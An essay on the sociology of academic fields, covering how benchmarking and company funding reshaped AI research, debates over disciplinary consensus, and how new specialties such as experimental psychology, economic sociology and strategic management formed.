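Almost no field depends on reputation alone. Universities pay salaries, provide buildings and supply students, and they expect something in return. Whitley describes a dual system in which employers share control with the leading members of each field. Researchers keep a good deal of autonomy as long as universities hire and promote on the advice of specialists.

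A company can employ people with the same skills but choose their problems, move them to another project or forbid them to publish. A chemist at a drug company who discovers something remarkable may get a bonus but remain unknown to other chemists. If the company also hires people for their publications, her reputation among chemists still matters, but she can add to it only when her employer lets her.

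Whoever controls scarce equipment has a similar power. An observatory can't give telescope time to every astronomer who wants it, so someone has to choose among the proposals. When a committee of astronomers does this, astronomers decide what to observe, even if the government pays for the telescope. If officials chose instead, astronomers would have to write proposals that appealed to officials.

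Pressure can also come from other academics. *Characterising Information Systems in Australia* (Ridley, 2006) reports Hirschheim and Klein's view that scholars from other disciplines controlled the rewards in information systems and pushed its research to become more theoretical. This might make the field look more respectable, but Hirschheim and Klein thought the field would also become less useful to the people who run computer systems, and therefore less viable.

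A field can have several outside audiences without being under outside control. Researchers with many possible funders can use support from one to bargain with another, which gives individuals more freedom but makes the field harder for its own elite to govern. A single dominant funder has much more power over researchers, as those in AI found in the 1980s.

### How benchmarking took over AI research

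Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, tell the history of AI research from 1956 to 2021 through how researchers judged one another's work. They interviewed 45 people, including former officials at the American military research agency DARPA, and read archives and old conference papers. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for five approaches to AI and estimated how quickly researchers published on each.

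The early researchers had plenty of money and very little supervision. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's first computing programmes, believed in funding people instead of projects. The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades it made similar grants to a few leaders at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The grantees helped plan the agency's programme, and officials explained the military value of the work themselves when the grantees' own attempts were too embarrassing.

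These researchers could not agree on what intelligence was. John McCarthy wanted to build it from formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected it to emerge from many simple modules working together. Computers were too weak to settle the disagreement, so each camp demonstrated its ideas on puzzles and toy worlds. Grantees avoided criticising one another in front of officials. The officials lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they tried to judge it by how confident the speakers seemed.

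Koch and Peterson describe early AI as autonomous, and in one sense it was, because funders left the researchers alone. But by Whitley's conditions it was a poor example of a self-governing field, because it had no agreed standards for telling good work from bad. Whitley classed it as a professional adhocracy, but it had a few powerful leaders and rival schools, so it resembles his polycentric oligarchy at least as much.

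Funding collapsed in the late 1980s, after companies had spent heavily on rule-based "expert systems" that did not perform as promised. By then DARPA had begun to try a different approach, a speech recognition competition that an official named Allen Sears proposed in 1985. Teams would build programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

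In the first contest, in 1987, Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, and the company BBN entered a statistical model that estimated which words had most likely produced a sequence of sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, and when five more teams joined the following year, the statistical approach won easily. Comparing the systems by a single score settled an argument that researchers had debated for years.

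Researchers now call such a test a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits. A model learns from one set of images and then labels 10,000 others. If it gets 9,900 right, its score is 99 percent. Even an official who knows nothing about how the model works can understand that result.

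Benchmarks spread from speech to language and vision. Koch and Peterson report that a record score gradually became necessary, but not sufficient, for publishing at the main conferences. Through the 1990s and 2000s, reviewers still gave weight to mathematical theory and to how much data a method needed, and several families of methods flourished at once.

Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to identify objects in photographs, with an error rate about ten percentage points lower than its nearest rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it was much larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers, and its builders had trained it on graphics cards made for video games. Among the 90,000 papers, the number on deep learning, which uses such many-layered networks, rose sharply from 2013. The number on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their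 share of the fast-growing field shrank.

The cost of large networks moved power to companies. According to Koch and Peterson, the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, and Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Universities increasingly trained people for industry and relied on companies for data, models and computing power. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, in which researchers pursue one approach and judge it by predictive accuracy alone.

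They conclude that AI researchers made their most dramatic progress after giving up much of their autonomy, and largely because they gave it up, which is awkward for anyone who believes that science needs autonomy. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a paper on the same history, adds that deep learning and benchmarking strengthened each other. Large networks were so hard to understand that reviewers had to rely mostly on benchmark scores.

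### Did outsiders really impose it?

The history is persuasive about speech recognition, where the interviewees include people who set up the contests. It is less clear that outsiders imposed benchmarking on the rest of the field. Researchers interested in machine learning had held their own workshop in 1981, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how David Aha, a graduate student, later compiled datasets that anyone could download. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and attributes them to little more than common sense.

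Publication counts also can't show why the other methods stalled. Benchmarks may have given deep learning an unfair advantage by ignoring its costs and opacity. Or deep learning may have been better at most of what people wanted from AI, and researchers would have moved to it under any sensible system of evaluation. Koch and Peterson allow that both explanations may be partly right. The Max Planck researchers, who regard the deep learning revolution as a triumph for benchmarking, put more weight on its success.

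The argument about the limits of scale has held up least well. François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher then at Google, told Koch and Peterson that the field had been in "diminishing returns territory for years". Models have improved enormously since then, including in mathematics and programming. Bigger networks account for only part of the improvement. Companies also began training models to reason at length on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the kind of automatic scoring used in benchmarks became part of training.

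Benchmarks have also changed since the 1990s, when each one measured a single task, such as transcribing speech. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight and finds that many are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and mathematics. It concludes that they serve marketing more than measurement. If so, the audience for a good score now includes customers and investors, who have no part in Whitley's system of reputations.

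Companies have also become more secretive. Koch and Peterson describe an industry that normally published its methods and shared its datasets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave detailed benchmark results but omitted the model's size, training data and training method. Other researchers therefore could not check the work or build on it as a reputational system requires.

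### Machine learning in 2026, in Whitley's terms

Machine learning easily meets Whitley's condition about objects and language, since it has its own models, datasets and vocabulary. Its functional dependence is also high, meaning that its researchers depend heavily on one another's work. A typical paper starts from a model that someone else trained, uses standard software and reports results on familiar benchmarks.

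The field also has its own venues. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) places ICLR closest to the core of deep learning research, and the older ICML and NeurIPS in a second layer. Papers at these conferences help people get jobs in companies as well as universities, so reputation still matters.

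No small elite can easily control what the conferences publish, however, because the largest have grown so fast that they need thousands of reviewers. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Strategic dependence among peers is low, because an author with a good result needs to convince only a few reviewers, rather than the whole field, that her problem is important, and a high score helps her do that.

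Technical uncertainty is harder to classify. Researchers can measure a score exactly and can usually expect a larger model to do better, but they often can't explain why a method works. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that random variation between training runs can exceed the gains papers report, and argues that a model's apparent superiority often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method.

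Researchers also disagree about goals. That paper proposes judging work by its ideas, while *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* calls for a single, constantly updated and quality-controlled system of benchmarks. A field with settled standards would not need such proposals. Still, most researchers have agreed for over a decade that deep learning is the approach to pursue. AI may now best match the type of field that Whitley illustrates with twentieth-century chemistry, in which common techniques hold a field together without much need for a central elite. In 1984 he put AI among fields with less agreement about their goals.

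No type in the scheme fully describes the companies' position. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how the order of the training data affects a very large model. Her university can't afford the experiment, so she applies to a company that can. There she must persuade a manager to give her computing time, and the manager has to weigh her idea against the next product. If the experiment works, the company decides whether she may publish it. Her peers can judge only work that the company has agreed both to support and to let her publish.

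In Whitley's terms, machine learning researchers have kept a good deal of control over methods and over what their conferences accept, but they have much less control over which large experiments are run. This division of control also affects AI safety researchers who work for AI companies or submit to these conferences.

### Does a field need to agree in order to survive?

Organisation studies, which examines how firms and other organisations work, is part of what Whitley classed as a fragmented adhocracy. Jeffrey Pfeffer (1993), a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, warned in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* that because researchers in his field agreed on so little, it would lose resources and might lose its independence to a more unified rival, probably economics.

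He drew on two decades of research into paradigm development, sociologists' term for how far members of a field agree on theories, methods and important questions. In one survey, professors ranked seven disciplines by their level of consensus. Other researchers used indirect signs, such as the longest chain of courses in which each is a prerequisite for the next. A physics department can have a long chain because its members agree on what students must learn first. A scale built from such signs correlated above 0.8 with the survey's ranking of the seven disciplines.

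Fields with more consensus received more grant money and larger budgets from their universities. Pfeffer himself found the effect on budgets at two campuses, even after accounting for each department's power. Journals in these fields also accepted more of the papers they received, typically 60 percent or more in the physical and biological sciences, against 20 percent or less in sociology or political science. In fields with little consensus, social connections mattered more. Grants from the National Science Foundation, for example, depended more on whether an applicant's university had someone on the advisory board.

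Pfeffer argued that these advantages compound. A field with money can do more research and reach firmer conclusions, which attract more money. Meanwhile, weaker neighbouring fields borrow its ideas. In a 1992 database search, he found more than 1,000 sociology articles that referred to economics, but only 580 economics articles on sociology. If this borrowing goes far enough, the stronger field absorbs the weaker one. It may then take up the weaker field's questions, but it won't necessarily answer them in the same way.

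Pfeffer thought that elites impose consensus on a field. He did not think it came only from the subject matter, since economists and sociologists both study people. Economists had criticised Robert Reich, who advised President-elect Clinton on the economy in 1992, for being a lawyer without a doctorate in economics. The Academy of Management, by contrast, chose officers and editors to represent different regions, career stages and points of view. Pfeffer found these ideals of representation attractive but thought they made agreement less likely. He wanted his colleagues to agree on some basic questions and on rules for choosing between theories, after which they could go on using a variety of methods.

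John Van Maanen, an ethnographer at MIT, replied in *Style as Theory* (1995). He called Pfeffer's views "insufferably smug" and objected to the idea that an elite should decide which work deserves attention. He argued that theorists persuade partly through the way they write, and that a committee has no neutral standard for ranking their theories. His main example was Karl Weick, an influential organisation theorist who wrote loose, allusive, open-ended essays. A field that enforced one form of argument would have trouble accommodating someone like Weick.

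Pfeffer and Van Maanen were partly arguing about different things. Pfeffer was worried about budgets and posts, while Van Maanen was worried that following Pfeffer's advice would limit researchers' thinking. Van Maanen could be right about the intellectual harm of conformity even if disunited fields do lose money.

Pfeffer's evidence on money is suggestive but not decisive. Physicists may receive larger grants because their equipment is expensive or because governments want what they produce. His citation counts don't adjust for the size of each field's literature. He also reports a contrary result from a University of California study, in which a department's level of consensus had no significant effect on how quickly its professors' pay advanced.

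The takeover Pfeffer feared has not happened. More than thirty years later, organisation studies still has its own journals and posts in business schools, and its members still disagree about theory. Business students need courses on managing people, and this demand for teaching may protect the field despite its disagreements, as with schools of education. Political science, which Pfeffer offered as a success, gives another reason to doubt his argument. Political scientists kept their own departments, but they reached greater agreement largely because part of the discipline adopted the methods and assumptions of economists.

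Machine learning fits Pfeffer's argument better in one respect, because agreement on how to measure progress helped bring funding back after the collapse of the 1980s. But that agreement did not protect the field from outside control. DARPA chose many of the early tasks, and companies later supplied the computing power that the best scores required. A shared standard that outsiders can understand makes it easier for them to fund a field and to direct its research.

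## How do new specialties begin and gather members?

Abbott and Whitley write mostly about fields that already have members, standards and something to defend. A new specialty usually starts with a few people who hold jobs in an older discipline and could return to ordinary work in it at any time. Sociologists disagree about what turns these people into a group. Some emphasise the job market, others who trains whom, and others how scientists organise when colleagues resist them.

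### Physiologists in philosophy chairs

By the middle of the nineteenth century, scholars in several countries had the ideas they needed for an experimental science of the mind, but only experimenters in Germany trained a continuous line of successors. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, attributed the difference to academic careers. They argued that ideas for a new science are often available for a long time, but lead to lasting growth only where people can use them to create a new occupation for themselves.

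German physiology had expanded quickly, and by about 1870 fairly young men held most of its chairs. A physiologist could become a professor sooner by moving into philosophy, where the chances of a chair were better, but he would lose some prestige as a scientist because philosophy had a lower standing. He could limit that loss by applying his laboratory methods to questions that philosophers already asked, such as those about perception. Ben-David and Collins called this combination of two jobs role hybridisation.

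Their main example is Wilhelm Wundt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, he took his doctorate in medicine at Heidelberg and worked there as assistant to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. When Helmholtz left for Berlin in 1871, the university passed over Wundt as his replacement. Wundt took a chair of philosophy at Zürich in 1874 and moved in 1875 to a better one at Leipzig, where he opened a psychology laboratory in 1879.

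Ben-David and Collins traced who had taught whom among German philosophers and psychologists, and found that many of the later experimenters descended from a few founders. Britain and France had gifted psychologists but no comparable lines of descent. Francis Galton, who devised some of the first mental tests, had a private income and did not need to turn his interest into an academic post. French institutions could make room for an eminent individual without creating a job that his students could later fill. American universities were growing fast and largely imported the new academic role from Germany. By 1900 the United States had 43 psychology laboratories, and Wilhelm Wundt's students had founded 12 of them.

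That last figure comes from Kusch (1995), *Psychologism*, a history of the quarrel between German philosophers and psychologists. The book also cites a contemporary's count, in which experimental psychologists held three of the 39 full professorships in philosophy in 1892 and ten of the 44 in 1913. Seven of those ten had studied with Wundt or one of his students.

The comparison between countries is more persuasive than the German story alone, because similar ideas had different results under different job markets. But the four countries also differed in many other ways, and later historians have corrected the German account. Dorothy Ross and Mitchell Ash pointed out that philosophy chairs were harder to win than Ben-David and Collins had assumed, so a candidate may have taken up experiments to stand out among other philosophers. That would also explain the other founders better, because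 Wundt was the only leading figure in early experimental psychology without a formal education in philosophy. Franz Brentano, for example, began as a scholar of Aristotle and asked the Austrian government for a psychology laboratory in the 1870s. The story of a physiologist changing fields to win a chair therefore fits Wundt fairly well, but not most of his colleagues. Kusch accepts these corrections but keeps the idea of the hybrid role, because both the psychologists and their critics argued about whether one person could properly do both jobs.

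The number of critics grew as psychologists won more chairs. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against giving any more philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Kusch uses the term "role purification" for such efforts to separate the philosopher's job from the psychologist's again. Wundt opposed the separation because he thought psychology needed philosophy. Psychology had grown by filling posts in philosophy, and German psychologists did not get their own professional degree until 1941.

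### From a loose network to a training centre

A blocked career may explain why someone wants to found a specialty, but a founder also needs followers. Nicholas Mullins described how groups attract followers in *Theories and Theory Groups in Contemporary American Sociology* (1973). He had belonged to a circle at Harvard that studied society by mapping the ties between people, and he applied the same approach to scientists.

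In Mullins's account, researchers interested in a topic at first work separately. Then a piece of work excites a few of them, and they begin to exchange drafts, cite one another and recommend one another's students. Mullins calls this the network stage. The network becomes a cluster when several members gather at one or two universities, with students around them, and begin to think of themselves as a group. If their work succeeds, the students find jobs elsewhere and take the approach with them. The group is then a specialty. It has textbooks, and some of its members have never met the founders, so it loses much of the closeness that held the cluster together.

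Two kinds of leader matter to a new specialty. An intellectual leader supplies the ideas and tells the others what good work looks like. An organiser finds money and jobs, arranges meetings and gets papers published. One person can do both, but brilliant theorists are often poor at raising money. The group also needs a training centre, where students can learn from several members at once and from one another.

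Mullins had worked out the stages in an earlier study of the phage group, whose members helped found molecular biology. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. In the 1940s Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same few phages so they could compare results. From 1945 the group ran a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor that taught physicists and biologists the techniques in a few weeks. Many who later spread the approach had taken the course or worked with someone who had.

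The theory implies that a good idea with no training centre will probably remain one person's idea. It also implies that a cluster is fragile, since a group concentrated in one department can lose its students and meeting place if a leader dies or moves. Mullins did not expect every group to reach the last stage, and he cited small-group research in sociology as one that had failed. Even so, his sequence resembles the steady progression through stages that Abbott rejected for the professions. It describes successful groups well but gives little help in predicting which groups at the network stage will go further.

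### New research programmes as movements

Mullins pays more attention to the group than to its opponents. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, make resistance central, defining such a movement as an organised, collective effort to pursue a more or less coherent research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". Because posts, money and attention are limited and unequally distributed, participants are also trying to change who gets them, which makes the movement political even if its subject has nothing to do with politics.

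On this definition, a group of chemists who want chemistry departments to hire fewer people like their present professors is probably a movement, but a group who adopt a better instrument that everyone welcomes is not. Movements are also temporary. If one succeeds, its programme becomes normal work and the campaigning stops.

Frickel and Gross drew on sociologists' studies of political protest and on a varied set of successes and failures in science and scholarship. They offer four propositions:

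- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members can get resources such as jobs, research money, rare equipment and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can spend time with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on how well members frame their ideas, that is, present them in terms that matter to the people they want to persuade.

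The first proposition is plausible because famous professors with secure jobs risk less than junior researchers when they offend colleagues, and their colleagues are more likely to listen to them. Newcomers can bring discontent too. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on the theory, repeats the example of the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the accepted views did not do justice to their own experience.

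The recruitment sites in the third proposition include laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. AI safety's fellowships and online forums are also recruitment sites. A doctoral student who spends a summer in a laboratory where everyone works on a movement's new problem learns the methods, makes friends and finds someone who will write her a reference. If she only reads the movement's manifesto, she may admire it and carry on with her old project.

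Framing a new specialty partly means appealing to researchers' intellectual identity, the kind of researcher they believe themselves to be. An economist who thinks of herself as rigorous will be more interested in a new topic if its advocates present it as a hard measurement problem than if they present it as a revolt against mathematics.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the phrase "general theory". The propositions list conditions that help or hinder a movement, but Frickel and Gross say rather little about how a particular laboratory, grant or slogan produced its results. The fourth proposition risks being circular in the same way as Abbott's claim about portable knowledge, if the only evidence that a message suited its audience is that the audience joined. A fair test would require judging the message before knowing the outcome, which historians can rarely do.

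### Genetic toxicology: a specialty with open borders

Frickel had already studied one such movement in *Chemical Consequences* (2004). Geneticists had known since the 1940s that some chemicals, such as mustard gas, cause mutations, and had mostly used them as laboratory tools. In the 1960s some geneticists began to worry that whole populations were taking in pesticides, food additives and drugs that nobody had tested for genetic damage. A chemical could pass an ordinary toxicity test and still harm the children or grandchildren of people exposed to it.

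Some of the worried scientists had high standing. Alexander Hollaender, who led the founding of the Environmental Mutagen Society in 1969, had for many years directed biological research at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory that studied the effects of radiation. An information centre there collected the scattered literature on which chemicals caused mutations. The scientists could also present chemicals as a danger like radiation, which the public and other geneticists already took seriously.

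In the early 1970s the biochemist Bruce Ames developed a cheap test for chemicals that cause mutations. He used bacteria with a defect that stopped them making histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. On a dish with almost no histidine, these bacteria rarely form colonies unless a mutation repairs the defect. If many more colonies grow on a dish with the chemical being tested than on one without it, the chemical probably causes mutations. The test took about two days, and a toxicologist who knew little genetics could run it.

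According to Frickel, genetic toxicologists built an interdiscipline with open membership instead of trying to become a branch of genetics with strict entry requirements. Their society welcomed scientists from universities, government laboratories, regulatory agencies and chemical companies. Campaigning in its own name might have damaged its scientific credibility, and the society largely avoided it. Many members wanted regulators to act, but they worked alongside people whose employers made the chemicals in question.

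Genetic toxicology kept its boundaries with other fields open, which suited a specialty whose work was needed in many places. In 1976 the US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which named mutation among the harms that regulators could require companies to test for. Genetic toxicologists could then find work in testing and regulation without having departments of their own. The case fits all four of Frickel and Gross's propositions, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because Frickel had studied it before he and Gross wrote the theory.

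### The new economic sociology: one label for several groups

New economic sociologists study markets and firms as networks of people who know, trust and influence one another. The founders of this approach wanted to win a place within sociology. Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where Did the New Economic Sociology Come From?*, identified 31 of the field's key authors, collected their CVs and counted how often they cited one another between 1980 and 2000.

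Mullins's scheme fits the early years quite well. The intellectual leader was Harrison White, who had doctorates in theoretical physics and sociology and led the Harvard circle Mullins had belonged to. Nearly half of the 31 had direct or indirect links to him. Economists such as Becker had begun to work on sociologists' problems, and White said in 1978 that sociologists should work on economists' problems in return. But only two of the 30 doctoral theses he supervised at Harvard were in economic sociology.

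More of the early work came from the State University of New York at Stony Brook, a much less prestigious university that had opened in 1956. Two of White's former students, Michael Schwartz and Mark Granovetter, taught there, as did Charles Perrow, an expert on organisations. Schwartz and his students traced which company directors sat on several boards, and found that large New York banks and insurers were at the centre of the network. One sociologist told Convert and Heilbron that the Stony Brook group were "really Marxists who caught on to network analysis".

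Nobody yet thought of the research on networks and the research on how organisations come to resemble each other as one specialty. Between 1980 and 1985 the network researchers cited one another regularly but never cited the sociologists studying organisational resemblance. In 1985 Granovetter published an article that became the new specialty's manifesto. He argued that economists treat buyers and sellers as isolated from one another, although their dealings depend on their existing relationships. From 1986, others in the group cited an average of 19 of the 31 authors, compared with about 12 in the preceding years.

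The shared label, "economic sociology", came mostly from Granovetter and Richard Swedberg, a Swedish sociologist. It was an old European term, which let them claim Max Weber as an ancestor. It also separated their work from "economy and society", a course title that a quarter of American sociology departments used in 1984 but that many sociologists associated with an outdated theory. In 1985 Amitai Etzioni announced a rival, "socioeconomics", as an interdisciplinary field with a moral purpose, and a few years later he founded an international society for it. Granovetter and Swedberg chose to stay inside sociology, which already had departments, journals and the American Sociological Association.

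The new economic sociologists soon had money as well. The Russell Sage Foundation, which supports social research, approached Granovetter in 1987 and later paid for a seminar in New York in 1990–91. In 1994, Swedberg and Neil Smelser published an 800-page handbook. Convert and Heilbron think it did much to create the specialty it was supposed to survey. The economic sociologists had formed a coalition without agreeing on a theory. Convert and Heilbron also found that the label changed who cited whom much more than it changed the work people did. Network analysts kept studying networks, and the few researchers who studied the cultural meaning of money remained marginal.

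The members agreed most clearly on what they were not, which included orthodox economists and interdisciplinary reformers. This fits poorly with Frickel and Gross's expectation that a movement will have a fairly coherent programme. Perhaps a common opponent is enough for a specialty that can rely on its parent discipline for academic posts and standards. Etzioni's socioeconomists had no parent discipline, so they had to build more for themselves.

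Convert and Heilbron add that the founders' contacts and skill cannot explain the timing. American universities awarded about 150 doctorates in sociology in 1960 and 734 in 1976, and then demand for sociology professors fell sharply. Business schools, meanwhile, were expanding and wanted people who understood organisations. Nearly half of the 31 authors taught in a business school at some point, often alongside economists who dismissed their work. Convert and Heilbron criticise earlier theories, including role hybridisation, mainly for putting too much emphasis on moves within the academic world and too little on conditions outside it.

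The complaint is slightly unfair to Ben-David and Collins, since the business schools look like a new example of the process they described. Sociologists with poor prospects moved to where the jobs were and took their methods with them. Robert Eccles, one of White's students, later gave up a tenured post at Harvard Business School to become a consultant, and others began to write advice books for managers. An employer outside the parent discipline can help a specialty grow and later draw its members into different work.

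### What each account would lead one to expect

These accounts suggest different ways to predict the next new specialty. Ben-David and Collins would look for a crowded discipline where a neighbouring one has vacancies. Mullins would look for a department or summer school where several people with the same unusual interest are training students together. Frickel and Gross would look for complaints from important people who have money, meeting places and a message that appeals to their colleagues.

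The accounts disagree most about who starts new specialties. In the first, the founder is an ambitious person whose normal career route is blocked, as Wundt's was. Frickel and Gross expect founders to be people who have already succeeded, such as Hollaender and White. Both accounts may be right about different members of the same group. White did not need a new specialty to make his career, but the younger sociologists who went to business schools had good reason to want one.

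These accounts also differ on how a specialty's development ends. Ben-David and Collins expect it to produce a new occupation, while Mullins expects an established specialty whose members have dispersed. Frickel and Gross ask only whether the movement gains some institutional stability, so their theory can count as successes both genetic toxicology, which spread across several disciplines, and economic sociology, which settled inside one. This makes the theory widely applicable but less useful for predicting whether a specialty will become independent. Hambrick and Chen later built a movement model to address that narrower question.

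The theory has also attracted interest outside sociology. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, and asked who might use such research. Frickel thought the obvious users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. He argued that ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances, and that it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. But he said the theory was "still under development" as a guide to building those networks and alliances.

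Frickel also warned that even detailed case studies do not by themselves establish general patterns. He wanted researchers to compare disciplines and countries, and find out whether movements come in waves as political protests do. Social psychology and criminology emerged at around the same time in the 1930s, and universities created several new programmes in the 1970s, including women's studies and African American studies. But he had not yet found a systematic way to identify and count such movements over long periods, and he asked readers for suggestions.

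## Why did strategic management become a field while international business was absorbed?

Around 1970, professors in American business schools were trying to establish three new subjects. Strategic management is about how a whole company should compete, including which businesses it should be in. International business is about companies that work across borders, and social issues in management is about what companies owe to the rest of society. Only strategic management gained secure posts of its own at many leading schools. International business lost departments while its topics spread into courses in other subjects, and social issues in management survived as a marginal subject.

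Hambrick and Chen (2008) compared the three in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, although they based their theory mainly on strategic management. Frickel and Gross had written about movements that try to change a field's research against resistance. The newcomers in Hambrick and Chen's theory have a more modest aim. They want established professors to accept them as colleagues, and they have to ask carefully because those professors sit on the committees that decide who gets tenure.

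### How newcomers gain admission

In the model, an aspiring field has to differentiate itself, mobilise and build legitimacy. It differentiates itself by showing that it studies something important that existing fields don't cover. It mobilises by bringing people and resources together so that members can act as a group. It builds legitimacy by persuading established scholars that its work meets academic standards.

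Hambrick and Chen set out ten propositions about why some aspiring fields win acceptance. The three tasks suggest what should help. A group can differentiate itself more easily if its problem is plainly important and neighbouring fields neglect it. The group can mobilise more easily if an outside change brings in students or money and its members share a grievance. Established scholars are more likely to accept its work if it uses methods they already respect.

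A new field has to show that it differs from established fields while also earning their respect, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a strategy researcher wants to know why a few airlines stay profitable while most lose money. To justify her post, she has to argue that finance professors study how an airline borrows and marketing professors study how it sells tickets, but neither group studies how all its decisions fit together. To get tenure, she has to convince those same professors that her research is sound, so she will probably collect data on forty airlines and analyse them with statistical methods an economist would recognise. If her work is too unfamiliar, the tenure committee may not be able to tell whether it is any good, but a dean may ask why an economist couldn't do it if it looks too much like economics.

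### From a required course to a field

Strategic management grew out of a course called business policy. In 1969 the association that accredits American business schools began requiring such a course, so any school that wanted accreditation needed someone to teach it.

This created teaching jobs but brought policy scholars little respect. A school could meet the rule by borrowing a professor from another subject or hiring a retired executive. Policy scholars who wanted academic careers had to satisfy colleagues from older fields, but those colleagues did not accept their research, and in the late 1970s some schools refused them tenure. The refusals gave younger scholars a strong reason to organise.

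In 1977 researchers in the subject held a conference in Pittsburgh. Their later society and journal used the name "strategic management" instead of "business policy". The new name probably helped with differentiation, because "business policy" was the name of a course, while "strategic management" could describe a research subject. But according to the Academy of Management, the main association of management professors, its Business Policy and Strategy division became the Strategic Management division only in 2017.

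The movement then acquired the Strategic Management Society and a journal, the *Strategic Management Journal*. Hambrick and Chen date both to 1980, while the *SMS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) dates the society to 1981. The society admitted executives and consultants as well as academics, so it had support outside the universities whose approval its members were seeking.

The field then grew substantially. By 2025 the Strategic Management Society had 2,477 members in 75 countries and published three journals. The Academy of Management's *Divisions and Interest Groups* lists 5,025 members in strategic management, second only to organizational behavior with 5,851. For the earlier decades, Hambrick and Chen point to increases in strategy articles in leading management journals and in strategy scholars on those journals' editorial boards.

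Gaining respectability may have distanced strategic management from practitioners. The society set out to bring academics and practitioners together, and more than forty years later its board still lists collaboration between them as one of three strategic priorities. This is weak evidence, since the board might keep a priority that the society already meets well. But it fits Abbott's observation that people who take university posts come to care most about what other academics think.

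### Oblique competition

The new journal also helped strategy researchers compete without confronting the established management journals, an approach Hambrick and Chen call oblique competition. In the 1970s, a policy scholar who wanted tenure needed articles in respected management journals, whose editors and reviewers mostly came from other specialties. Accusing those journals of bias would have annoyed some of the people whose approval strategy researchers most needed.

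Strategy scholars instead started their own journal, which gave them a place to publish and competed with the older journals for authors and readers. Once good strategy papers were appearing there and attracting citations, editors of the older journals would have had a reason to want some of them. To choose well, those editors would have needed reviewers who knew the subject. If some of those reviewers then joined the editorial boards, later strategy papers would have received a more sympathetic reading.

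The older journals therefore opened up to strategy research without being attacked. This mattered because a specialist journal can't easily establish a field's standing by itself. A finance professor on a tenure committee might suspect that strategy researchers were publishing one another in their own journal, but she would find it harder to dismiss an article in a general management journal that had also rejected many papers from other specialties.

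It is hard to know how much of the change the new journal caused. Business schools were hiring more strategy teachers, who would have sent more papers to the older journals anyway. Journals also grew. The *Academy of Management Journal* went from four issues a year in the 1960s to six in the early 1990s, so it could print more strategy articles without giving strategy a larger share. To separate these explanations, it would help to know whether the journals that lost the most strategy papers to the new journal were also the quickest to become more open to strategy research.

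### Why international business had less reason to fight

International business was absorbed even though its subject was important and attracted plenty of public interest. Hambrick and Chen point out that its scholars still belonged to other fields. Someone who studied exchange rates could get tenure as a finance professor, and someone who studied how Japanese shoppers choose cars could get it as a marketing professor. These scholars would have welcomed a separate field but didn't need one. Many policy scholars had no such alternative, as the tenure refusals showed.

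International business was also easy to divide. Every part of a company has an international side, so each existing department could teach an international version of its own subject. Strategy was harder to divide because its advocates said the important question was how the parts of a company fit together. A marketing department that took over only the marketing part of strategy would have left that question out.

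Accreditation rules may have widened the difference. The 1969 rule called for a course in policy, which needed a teacher. For international business, the same accrediting association requires only that the curriculum have a global component. A school can meet that requirement by adding a chapter on foreign markets to its marketing course, without creating a new post. Robert Grosse complained about this practice in *Making AIB and Our Field of IB More Legitimate and Relevant* (2017), a special issue of the magazine of the Academy of International Business, the field's scholarly association. He thought it was a mistake to treat an extra chapter as a replacement for a course, and that this mistake had reduced demand for separate courses and marginalised the field.

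Business schools also closed international business departments by merging them into management, marketing or strategy. *What's happening to international business?* (Michailova and Tienari, 2014) discusses how such mergers affect scholars' sense of identity. Both authors had recently been through them, one as an international business scholar and the other as a management scholar. Strategy, which had been struggling for acceptance in the 1970s, could now absorb a field that had once been its peer.

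More recent figures come from a survey of 192 business schools around the world in 2020. Dau, Beugelsdijk and colleagues, in *What Makes International Business Unique and Important as a Field*, report how these schools organise their international business professors:

| Arrangement | Share of schools |
|---|---|
| In other departments, not identified as international business faculty | 49% |
| In other departments, but identified as international business faculty | 16% |
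| In other departments and also in an international business centre | 19% |
| In a separate international business department | 16% |

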